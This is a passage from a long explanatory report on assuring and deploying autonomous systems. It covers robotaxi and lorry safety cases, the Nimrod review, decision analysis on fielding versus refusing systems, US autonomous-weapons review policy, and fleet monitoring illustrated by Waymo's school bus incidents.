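The University of York's methods specify more of the argument itself. AMLAS, first published in 2021, covers a single machine-learned component. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system's safety, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage comes with a template argument. For the taxis, developers would have to turn "recognises closed lanes" into a measurable requirement, such as detecting a line of cones from 60 metres away, and verify it with data they hadn't used in training. SACE, published in 2022, covers the whole autonomous system in its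 surroundings, including what happens when it leaves its operational design domain. A company could use AMLAS for the network that detects cones and SACE for the taxi as a whole.

None of the four documents sets a failure rate that every vehicle must meet, so a company can follow all of them and still deploy a dangerous taxi if it has set a poor target or misjudged its evidence.

### Guarding a learned component or trusting it

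A safety case for an autonomous car must cover trained networks whose workings nobody fully understands. For conventional software, engineers aim to show that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that any extra code does no harm. They can't do this for a trained network that interprets camera images, because it has no complete specification to check against.

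Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the safety argument should depend as little as possible on machine-learned components. Under this approach, which they call the dependability perspective, developers should surround these components with simpler, well-understood parts that check their behaviour, and base the safety claim on the simpler parts. Under the opposing trustworthiness perspective, developers seek confidence in the network itself by carefully training, testing and examining it. AMLAS is a systematic method for doing so.

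Bloomfield and Rushby object that people who take the second approach often fail to assess realistically how much harm the system could do and how much confidence that requires. They also think much of the research tries to guarantee the wrong property, robustness, which means that a tiny change to an image won't change the network's answer. A robust network can still be wrong, for example if it consistently labels a kneeling worker as a sandbag. Methods that guarantee robustness have so far worked only on relatively simple systems, not on a self-driving car's object detector.

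Guards share a weakness with other runtime monitors because most of them need trained networks to perceive the world. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore describe a spectrum of designs between the two perspectives. They would consider even a guard with its own sensors and a separately trained network weakly assured at best, so their preferred designs base the safety case on a conventional backup, such as an emergency brake.

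The learned guard is still useful. In one example, the main system identifies an object in the road as a cardboard box and is ready to drive over it, but the backup detects an unidentified obstruction and brakes hard at the last moment. A learned guard that had also detected an obstruction could have changed lanes earlier, just in case. They also suggest fitting several backups, each suited to particular conditions, such as slow traffic or a motorway.

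Their argument is convincing where a simple backup can handle the hazard. A backup brake could probably protect the road worker, since the taxi is moving slowly towards something directly ahead and the brake can work without identifying it as a person. The argument is less convincing for a car turning across a busy junction, where even recognising the danger requires predicting what several drivers will do. The safety case then has to rely partly on the learned component, and whoever writes it should state how much.

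### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can be long, expensive and wrong. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official review, attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

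The Nimrod already had a safety case, which Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to extracts from the review in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years, finished in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's figures quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

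He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the review compared the work to archaeology. The people preparing the safety case dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have analysed it afresh and looked for gaps.

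This supports the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's broader criticism of safety cases. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is, and a neat tree of claims can make one-sided evidence look complete. Developers of driverless cars face the same temptation, often with a launch date approaching.

The review did not condemn the method. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. That is a strong claim about something that didn't happen, but it suggests that he blamed the way people did the work. He also proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", presumably to change what authors thought they were writing, but the government rejected the new name. It accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according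 to UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the military air-safety regulator set up after the review.

### Recording doubts and measuring confidence

Defenders of safety cases reply that authors can build the search for flaws into the document. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's format, a table in ordinary language that lists the context, each argument and its evidence. In response to Leveson's criticism, Favarò and colleagues added two columns, one for limitations and one for counter-arguments. In the counter-arguments column, authors have to describe alternatives and explain why they rejected them.

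An extra column helps only if somebody fills it in honestly. The Nimrod team could have written "fuel may leak near hot pipes" and then dismissed it with "no such fire in 30 years". A reviewer should therefore check what authors did about each defeater. New tests, a design change or a narrower claim are signs that they searched seriously, while a list of objections dismissed in a sentence each suggests that they did not. Bloomfield and Rushby set the demanding standard that a strong case should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible doubt remains that would overturn its conclusion.

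Authors can also state how confident they are. Their confidence in the overall claim may be lower than they expect, because doubts about the subclaims accumulate. Suppose an argument needs six subclaims and its authors are 95 per cent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or 74 per cent. In the worst case, where at most one subclaim can be false, it is 70 per cent.

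Doubt about the argument can also outweigh the risk that the argument describes. Suppose a company claims that its taxis strike a worker at most once in ten million passages, and it is 95 per cent sure of this. If it is wrong, the true rate is one in 10,000. The overall probability of a strike on each passage is then

0.95 × 0.0000001 + 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.0000051,

or about one in 200,000, which is 50 times the claimed rate. Almost all the risk comes from the 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong. Further reducing the claimed rate would achieve almost nothing, while finding and fixing a flaw in the argument could achieve a great deal.

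These probabilities are judgements, and an optimistic team will choose optimistic ones. They are still useful, because a reviewer can ask why the team chose 95 per cent, for example, and recalculate with 80 per cent.

### What Zoox has published

Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, published its safety case framework in August 2026, as it began charging passengers in Las Vegas. Its cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so Zoox couldn't first drive them millions of miles with a person ready to take over, as Waymo did with its cars. Zoox relied more on analysis and simulation, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026).

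Zoox (2026) describes how the company estimates the number of miles its cars will drive per collision, per injury and per death. The estimates add up the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the company's operations, including mistakes by remote staff. Zoox compares the estimates with human crash data, adjusted for the speeds of the roads it uses. It updates the safety case before every safety-relevant change and doesn't release the change unless the estimates meet its targets.

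Zoox acknowledges that such estimates can't adequately cover rare emergencies, so it keeps a separate set of simulated emergencies in which its car must do at least as well as an ordinary human driver. The car also has a collision checker, with its own perception, that can overrule the main system's planned path. If that perception is also machine-learned, Bloomfield and Rushby would count the checker as useful protection but not as an assured backup that a safety case could rely on.

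The framework describes a method that outsiders can criticise, but doesn't include the results. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers without defining "significantly", and that it doesn't publish its fleet's current figure. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the cars pass narrowly or easily, or how much the result depends on a single assumption.

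A Zoox vice president told Axios that 3 million miles of driving had given the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That distance is enough to test a prediction about collisions but not one about deaths, since human drivers at the US average rate would cause about 0.03 deaths over 3 million miles. Three weeks before it published the framework, Zoox recalled all 105 of its taxis after one failed to detect heavy smoke and drove into an active fire scene. It was the company's fourth software recall in about 13 months, according to The Next Web.

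### Who assesses the case, and who pays

An independent assessor can see the evidence that a company keeps private. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman defines a review as independent if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular conclusion. He considers organisational distance an inadequate test, because a reviewer from another department may still hold stock options that become worthless if the launch is late. UL 4600 requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and the basis for their competence. For life-critical systems, it also requires an outside body to accredit their independence. Koopman adds that a consultant who helped prepare a case can't then assess it.

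The lorry company Aurora has allowed an unusually broad review of its safety case. It published its framework of claims in 2021. Its case for driverless lorries that customers own and operate has about 550 claims, each assigned to a team that must produce the evidence for it. In June 2026 Edge Case, a safety engineering company, announced the result of a three-month audit of the case. Edge Case examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that it chose itself. It found the case well structured, in line with good practice and actively maintained.

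Aurora hired Edge Case for the audit, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no role in selecting projects or influencing reports. The announcement discloses the relationship, but Koopman's definition is meant to exclude this kind of incentive. The announcement doesn't give the fee, sample size or detailed findings, so readers can't tell whether Edge Case found serious problems that Aurora then fixed, found only small ones, or missed some.

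If ten of the 550 claims in a safety case are badly supported, an assessor who checks 50 claims at random has a 38 per cent chance of missing all ten. If only one claim is badly supported, the chance of missing it is 91 per cent. A random sample can reveal general carelessness, but an assessor looking for a possible catastrophe should examine every claim that could lead to deaths if it were false.

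Other audits have narrower aims. Waymo (2025) announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and found that it followed an industry guide and an international standard. TÜV SÜD examined procedures, namely how Waymo creates claims, identifies evidence and manages the process. Waymo reported no verdict on whether its cars are safe. Favarò and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that a well-made argument doesn't imply a good driving system.

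*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) calls systematic approaches to judging safety cases "underdeveloped" and proposes, as one step, tracing a new case's arguments to cases that experts have already reviewed. This would save time and expose obvious omissions. But if every company traced its arguments to the same reviewed cases, a hazard missing from those cases could go unnoticed across the industry.

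### Questions for rejecting a weak case

The *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the US consumer group Center for Auto Safety, gives regulators yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant has documented its operational design domain and passed an audit by competent independent auditors. These are a reasonable start, but the Nimrod team could have answered yes to several. The questions below are harder to satisfy with paperwork, and a reviewer should send a case back if its authors can't answer all of them.

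- **What would show that the main claim is false?** If the authors can't name a rate, a place and a software version, they haven't made a claim that anyone can judge.
- **Which evidence would look the same if the system were dangerous?** Thirty years without a fire and a certificate for good procedures both belong here.
- **Which assumptions depend on other people, and how will the developer find out when one stops being true?** Road crews don't tell taxi companies when a cone falls over.
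- **Which safeguards share a sensor, a training set or a map?** The authors shouldn't multiply the failure rates of safeguards that could fail together.
- **Which defeater led to the largest change in the design or the claim?** If none led to any change, the authors were probably confirming what they already believed.
- **How likely is it that the argument is wrong, and what would the risk be then?** A very low claimed failure rate means little without an answer.
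- **What has changed since the developer collected the evidence?** New software or a new city may make old results irrelevant.
- **Who chose and paid the assessor, and can the assessor stop the launch?** Koopman advises journalists to ask whether a company's safety board has an absolute veto.

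## Deciding whether to field, restrict or refuse the system

A reviewer can send back a weak safety case, but someone still has to decide whether to field, restrict or refuse the system. The evidence is rarely complete at that point, and waiting for complete evidence means refusing the system in the meantime. The Naval Postgraduate School quotes the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US military, on this dilemma. The armed forces can either field autonomous systems of unknown trustworthiness or limit themselves to what they can support with valid and compelling evidence.

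The first choice can lead to accepted unsafe operation, and the second to non-adoption of a system that might have helped.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The institute defines a trustworthy system as one that, when used correctly, dependably does what its users intend and dependably avoids doing undesirable things. The people meant to work with it must also dependably use it correctly. Ford's BlueCruise shows why this last requirement matters, since its safety relied on drivers watching the road, and the drivers in the two fatal crashes were not watching it.

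Trust is people's willingness to rely on the system, which may not match how trustworthy it is. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the two kinds of mismatch in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it.

| | The system is trustworthy | The system is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| People rely on it | Justified use | Misuse |
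| People do not rely on it | Disuse | Justified refusal |

Llorens, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Future Defining Innovations*, call these two errors over-trusting and under-trusting, and associate the first with danger and the second with inefficiency. "Inefficiency" is too mild a word when the system prevents deaths. If the air forces that use automatic ground collision avoidance had refused it, the pilots it has saved would probably have died.

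Misuse and disuse don't fully explain accepted unsafe operation and non-adoption. A commander who doesn't trust a system may still use it because the alternative looks worse. A regulator may refuse a sound system, without any error of judgement, because its maker can't show that it is sound. Using the table also requires knowing which column the system belongs in. This can be hard to tell, because not using a system doesn't reveal whether refusing it was right, and a dangerous system in service can look safe until it has an accident.

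### A worked decision

Suppose a city can run driverless buses on every route, restrict them to a few quiet routes in daylight, or keep its present buses. The software either is sound or has a hidden defect. The table gives invented payoffs in millions of dollars, including the value of any harm to the public. The last column gives the largest regret each choice could cause. Regret is the difference between a choice's payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances.

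| Choice | Sound software | Hidden defect | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 10 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Restrict | 4 | −50 | 50 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If p is the probability of a defect, the expected values are

field: 10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p
restrict: 4(1 − p) − 50p = 4 − 54p
refuse: 0.

Fielding has the highest expected value if p is below 6/956, or about 0.6 per cent. Restricting is best between that and 4/54, or about 7.4 per cent, and refusing is best above 4/54.

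Nobody can measure p directly, because the city is buying one design, which either has the defect or doesn't. Assessors have to judge how likely that design is to have the defect, and test results can change their judgement. Suppose they start with p at 5 per cent, and their tests would reveal 80 per cent of such defects. If the tests find nothing, p falls to about 1 per cent, which still favours restriction. A clean result would justify fielding the buses on every route only if the tests could reveal at least 88 per cent of such defects. The city should therefore ask how likely the tests were to find a defect, as well as whether they found one.

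A cautious city might instead choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. With these payoffs that option is always refusal, because the most the city can forgo by refusing is $10 million. The city can apply this rule without estimating the probability of a defect, which helps when nobody can agree on it. But then no test result can change the decision, and the city would refuse the buses even if the chance of a defect were one in a billion.

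The refusal also depends on the payoffs. If sound buses on every route were worth 60 instead of 10, refusing could cause a regret of 60 and restricting a regret of 56, so the rule would select restriction. Someone who wanted to block a system could do it by leaving benefits out of the table.

When assessors disagree about p, restriction risks a small loss for a much larger possible gain, which neither rule shows on its own. Suppose their estimates run from 0.3 to 3 per cent. Compared with fielding the buses everywhere, restricting them gives up about $3 million in expected value if p is 0.3 per cent, but gains about $23 million if p is 3 per cent. The restricted buses also produce evidence that can narrow the disagreement.

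### Who gains and who pays

The table treats the city as a single decision-maker that receives every benefit and bears every loss. *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, by the NASA engineers Morris, Maddalon and Miner, describes what happens when others bear some of the losses. A moral hazard exists when someone takes undue risks because another party will bear the loss. In the first kind they describe, the owner of an autonomous system fields it without accepting full responsibility for what it does. In the second, people near the machine come to trust it and behave less carefully. For example, a pedestrian might step into the road because the buses always stop. The engineers call their paper speculative, but the first kind of hazard follows from ordinary incentives.

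Suppose a private company runs the buses and would pay only a tenth of the losses from a defect, with victims and taxpayers bearing the rest. The company's expected value would favour fielding the buses everywhere until p reaches 5.9 per cent, almost ten times the limit for the city as a whole. At that probability, the expected value of fielding them is about minus $50 million when all losses are counted.

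Now suppose the company bears every loss but receives only a tenth of the benefits, because most of the benefits are injuries that strangers avoid. It will refuse the buses whenever p is above about 0.8 per cent, although restricted use would be worthwhile for society as a whole at up to 7.4 per cent. With the same machine and the same evidence, liability rules can therefore lead a company either to reject the system or to accept unsafe operation. Morris and colleagues suggest policy and liability for irresponsible behaviour as the usual remedies for the first kind of hazard. The example suggests that those who set liability rules should also consider who receives the benefits.

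### Pressures towards refusal

A single failure can make a crew stop using a system. If 500 crews try a system that fails once in 1,000 uses, about five crews will see a failure in their first ten uses. If those crews switch it off, they will never see the many successes that would correct their impression, and they may warn others. Parasuraman and Riley also blamed disuse on false alarms, which designers often cause by overlooking how rare the real hazard is. Pilots accepted Auto GCAS partly because it rarely interfered.

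When the evidence is too poor to show which of two systems is dangerous, officials have good reason to refuse both. Insurers have the same problem, and Topcu and colleagues list unavailable and unaffordable insurance among the results of poor assurance. Fear of blame makes officials more cautious, because investigators can trace a death to the official who approved the machine, but nobody can identify the people a rejected machine would have saved.

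### Pressures towards accepting danger

In war, delay can also cause deaths, so urgency is sometimes a sound reason to accept more risk. On 28 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo on equipment for stopping hostile drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. These requirements correct a bias, since the harm from delay is easy to overlook, but they also give an official who has doubts a reason to approve a request. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports the department's assurance that the memo doesn't authorise compromises to public safety.

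Competition can make fielding a risky system seem unavoidable. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026 carried by NDTV, says that under revised US targeting doctrine, the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also recognises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. But rivals' progress could be used to argue for any system, however unreliable. It would justify fielding one only if the system would do more harm to the enemy than to its own side and bystanders.

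Money already spent also adds to the pressure to field a system. A navy that has spent $900 million on a system can't recover the money by fielding it, but cancelling it means admitting that the money is gone.

Near misses are more deceptive because they feel like evidence of safety. Suppose one near miss in 100 would have been a disaster with slightly worse luck. A crew has an 82 per cent chance of getting through 20 such events unharmed. By then the crew may regard them as routine, although the 21st is as dangerous as the first. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had grown used to damaged seals. The Nimrod's 30 years of service encouraged a similar belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

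### RAND's case against waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many lives could be lost by not adopting driverless cars. They compared allowing the cars on sale once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Their report, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, models 500 scenarios for when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how quickly the cars improve.

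Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the difference at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* gives the same order of magnitude. Waiting led to about as many long-term deaths as early introduction in the best case, and to more than half a million additional deaths in the worst.

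A simplified calculation shows where such large numbers come from. If human drivers would cause D deaths a year, driverless cars cover a share s of the miles and they are safer by a fraction e, they prevent

D × s × e

deaths a year. With 35,000 deaths, a tenth of the miles and cars 10 per cent safer, they prevent 350. With half the miles and cars 90 per cent safer, they prevent 15,750. The early cars themselves save few lives. Most of the benefit comes from reaching the second situation sooner, because adoption starts earlier and the cars improve through use.

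The argument therefore depends on early use leading to wider use. If an early disaster delayed the second situation by a year, the lost benefit would equal 45 years of benefit from the first. The accidents in Tempe and San Francisco ended Uber's and Cruise's programmes, but Waymo went on to expand into more cities. The public appears to have punished particular companies more than the technology, although this is based on only two accidents, and neither killed a large number of people at once.

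Another objection is that a pedestrian killed by a driverless car never agreed to help improve it. Kalra and Groves could reply that nobody agrees to share the road with drunk drivers either, and that delay also exposes people to a risk they didn't choose. This is a good answer to the claim that waiting is neutral, but it doesn't settle how to treat the people who bear the early risk, particularly if they are mostly pedestrians while the benefits go mostly to passengers. A separate safety target for pedestrians and prompt compensation would meet much of the objection.

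The most practical difficulty is showing that a car is 10 per cent safer. At the US death rate for 2025, a fleet of such cars would have to drive about 25 billion miles to have a one-in-two chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95 per cent confidence. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo would need over 120 years to drive that far. If a car were 75 per cent safer, there would be about a two-in-three chance of demonstrating that it was safer than the average driver within 431 million miles. A regulator who applied the early policy would usually rely on injury data, simulation and analysis, and could easily approve a car that was slightly worse than a human driver.

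The model is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but a weaker one for the 10 per cent threshold. The choice between those standards matters less for Waymo, given its 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes, but it still matters for newer companies. The argument is harder to apply to weapons, because nobody has a comparable estimate of the lives that early use would save.

### How the US military decides

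US policy on autonomous weapons gives the final decision to a few senior officials. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Department of Defense requires two senior reviews of most such weapons, one before formal development and one before fielding. Three officials must all approve the weapon at each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

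If the US Navy wants a crewless boat with a gun, whether the boat needs these reviews depends on what the Navy intends it to do.

| Intended use | Senior review |
|---|---|
| An operator selects every target, and the boat has no autonomous mode | Not required |
| The boat defends a crewed ship against a sudden mass attack, and an operator can stop it | Not required, if it attacks equipment and not people |
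| The boat patrols a strait and attacks vessels it identifies as hostile | Required |

At the first review, the officials check that the design limits each attack to a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If the boat can't finish within those limits, it must stop or get input from an operator. The officials also check that the design accounts for people and objects that aren't targets, and that there is a plan for realistic tests. Before fielding, they check that the tests included possible enemy action, that trained operators can understand the boat and switch it off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Both reviews include a legal assessment. If engineers later change the boat's algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings, and the change is substantial and falls outside the original approval, the boat must go through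 both reviews again.

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, compares this directive with the 2012 version, which he helped to write. He notes that tests once had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, and now have to provide "sufficient confidence". He calls the new wording softer, though it is also more realistic, because no test programme can rule out a rare failure. But the directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives.

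The exemption for defence against sudden attacks deserves scrutiny because it probably covers a battery like Patriot when it defends a base under an operator's supervision. Patriot killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Limiting the exemption to weapons that target equipment would not have protected them, because a crewed aircraft counts as equipment. According to Scharre, the 2023 text widened the exemption to let supervised weapons defend crewless vehicles, or bases where no soldier is near enough to shut the weapon down by hand. The short time to respond to an attack is a good reason for a faster procedure, but the exemption applies to the weapon's approval, months or years before any attack, when there is usually time for a review.

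If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews. Weapons that receive a waiver must still meet the directive's separate testing requirement, as must weapons exempt from those reviews. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver, so a weapon fielded in an emergency could stay in service after the emergency ends.

### What changed in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The order calls for faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for reliable, controllable systems and rigorous testing. It's unclear whether the department met the deadline or what an updated text would change, so the 2023 version remains the best public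 guide to the procedure.

A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth warning that a hurried revision risked friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego also warned that if an autonomous weapon killed people in an allied country, the ally might withdraw the US military's right to use its bases or airspace. An enemy who knew this could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, which would make a rare failure more likely where it would do the most damage.

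By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but its approval doesn't make them law. The department has meanwhile continued to push for speed. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that guidance issued exactly two months later set deadlines for firming up the plan.

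Written policy is also a poor guide to practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February. Ten projects can't represent 300, some were at an early stage, and the principles are guidance that projects don't strictly have to follow. The survey still suggests that a project can move forward even if no one has turned the principles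 into requirements.

### Obstacles to getting the evidence

Senior officials can only judge the evidence that reaches them. In *Safe and Effective* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, examined how the US military tests autonomous systems and identified several reasons why good evidence is hard to get.

"Hidden AI" means AI components that users and testers don't know about. A tester who thinks a target tracker uses fixed rules may stop after a few typical cases, when a trained network would need many more, and this can lead to unsafe use. CNAS recommends contracts that oblige suppliers to disclose such components. It also wants developers to make systems explainable to operators early on, because a machine that learns unfamiliar tactics may perform better but still not be adopted if those tactics put off the people who have to test and use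 it.

Testers also cannot judge whether a system meets a principle such as "equitability" until someone turns it into a measurable level of performance. Technical scores may not predict success in the field, so CNAS recommends that developers, testers and operators revise the measures together. It also found a need for shared, validated simulators so that each programme does not have to build its own.

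CNAS also suggests broadening test safety policies to make testing more efficient, because a crewless machine poses a different risk to human life from a crewed one. More testing would help, but two accidents with US Navy drone boats in 2025 show that the remaining risk can be serious. In August, Reuters reported that a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. In a later test off California, one drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters attributed the accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies.

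The captain was rescued, and the tests exposed these faults before the boats were used in combat. In response, the Pentagon paused a contract with one software supplier, L3Harris, but did not abandon drone boats.

Since then, the department has had fewer independent staff to judge such results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said an internal review had found redundant functions. The military services carry out most of the tests, so the cut doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests. But under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for realistic operational testing and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met them. If it can examine fewer weapons closely, senior officials will have to rely more on the organisations that developed the weapons and want to field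 them.

### Whether restricted use can last

There is only weak evidence that these pressures always leave unreliable systems either unused or in dangerous use. Accidents lead to investigations, but a system that stays in a warehouse seldom leaves a record, and one that works without incident within sensible limits attracts little attention. The well-documented cases therefore overstate how common failures are, and nobody has counted how often each outcome occurs.

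Autonomous systems normally operate under restrictions. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to operate within limits of time and area, and Waymo's taxis serve only particular cities. Auto GCAS, in service since 2014, can perform only one manoeuvre, and only when a crash is imminent. Under the counter-drone memo, officials can give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

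In practice, a restriction can amount to refusing the system or to fielding it without restriction. The limits on Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns were closer to a refusal, if Hawley is right that they effectively took it out of combat. Uber's test cars had weather limits that the software didn't enforce. Ford restricted BlueCruise to certain highways, but this did not address the danger of inattentive drivers at high speed.

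In the bus example, restriction is worthwhile because it reduces the possible loss from 1,000 to 50 while keeping 4 of the 10 in benefits. If a defect could still cause a loss of more than 400 under restriction, or if the restricted service had no benefits, restriction would not have the highest expected value at any probability of a defect. A lasting restriction therefore has to prevent most of the harm and keep enough of the benefits to justify running the system.

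A restriction on an autonomous system has to withstand pressure to relax it. A city could program autonomous buses to refuse any route outside their approved area, and decide before service starts what evidence would justify adding a route. It could also make the permit expire after a year unless the operator produces that evidence. If the permit instead continued until somebody objected, a year without an accident could be used to argue for more routes, even if the buses had driven too few miles for that record to be good evidence of safety.

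## Watching the fielded system and checking that repairs work

A permit that expires unless the operator produces evidence works only if somebody collects that evidence. A fleet in service encounters more situations in a week than testers can stage in a year, so its owners can find failures that no trial revealed. The owners need to find these failures before one kills somebody, then check that each repair works on real streets.

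### Choosing what to count

Deaths are too rare to give much warning. Owners need to count events that happen more often and share the same causes, including near misses, in which the system did something dangerous but nobody got hurt. The hazard analysis is a good place to start, because analysts can count each unsafe action it lists, such as the taxi passing a stopped school bus.

A count of incidents means little without the number of opportunities for them to occur. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's taxis in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but that its crash rate per million miles is falling. School bus violations are better measured per bus encountered than per mile. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars safely handled "thousands of school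 bus encounters weekly", according to Education Week (2026). If that means 3,000 a week, the 20 citations Waymo received for passing school buses in Austin, Texas, in about 15 weeks of autumn 2025 would amount to one for every 2,250 encounters nationwide. At that rate, if failures were equally likely at every stop, testing the cars at 300 staged bus stops before release would have had only about a one in eight chance of revealing the problem.

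Owners also need a threshold at which they restrict the system. Suppose a fleet brakes late for roadworks twice a month on average, and its owners decide to restrict it after five such events in one month. If the events are independent, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 5 per cent of months. If the rate triples, there is a 71 per cent chance that the rule will be triggered in the first month. A threshold of four would raise these figures to 14 and 85 per cent.

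Before they see the data, the system's owners should decide how many events will trigger a restriction, because once that number is reached it's easy to find a reason why one of them shouldn't count. For some kinds of event, a single occurrence should be enough. The owners should also name the person who can impose the restriction.

### Who notices a failure first

Owners and regulators can learn about failures from the company's monitoring, from reports that the law requires, or from outsiders.

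| Source | Strength | Weakness | Example from Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company monitoring | Finds minor events and has the sensor data to explain them | Can miss errors that the software doesn't register, and outsiders may never hear of them | A taxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove past it |
| Compulsory crash reports | Cover every company | Leave out dangerous events without a crash | A taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica |
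| Outside complaints | Don't depend on the company's judgement or honesty | Depend on somebody seeing the event, so they don't give a reliable rate | School districts recorded taxis passing their buses |

The main US reporting rule for driverless cars is a standing order from the road safety regulator, NHTSA. Under the version issued in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes and can report lesser ones monthly. The order covers crashes, so a driverless taxi that drives past a school bus without touching anybody doesn't trigger a report. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation because of media reports, not a compulsory report like the one that prompted its Santa Monica investigation.

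Another federal rule requires a company to notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its vehicles have a safety defect. The company makes that decision, so the regulator may hear of a problem months after the engineers do. The company must then send eight quarterly and three annual follow-up reports, according to a recall letter from NHTSA (2026). These mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. That is useful when owners have to take their cars to a garage. But Waymo can update its whole fleet in two weeks, so the figure reaches 100 per cent whether or not the update works.

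States differ in how police can respond when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Texas and Arizona let police cite the car's registered owner. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver (Los Angeles Times, *Can driverless cars get tickets?*, 2025). A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police report such violations to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

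### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around the front of such a bus and down its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency judged that other similar incidents were highly likely.

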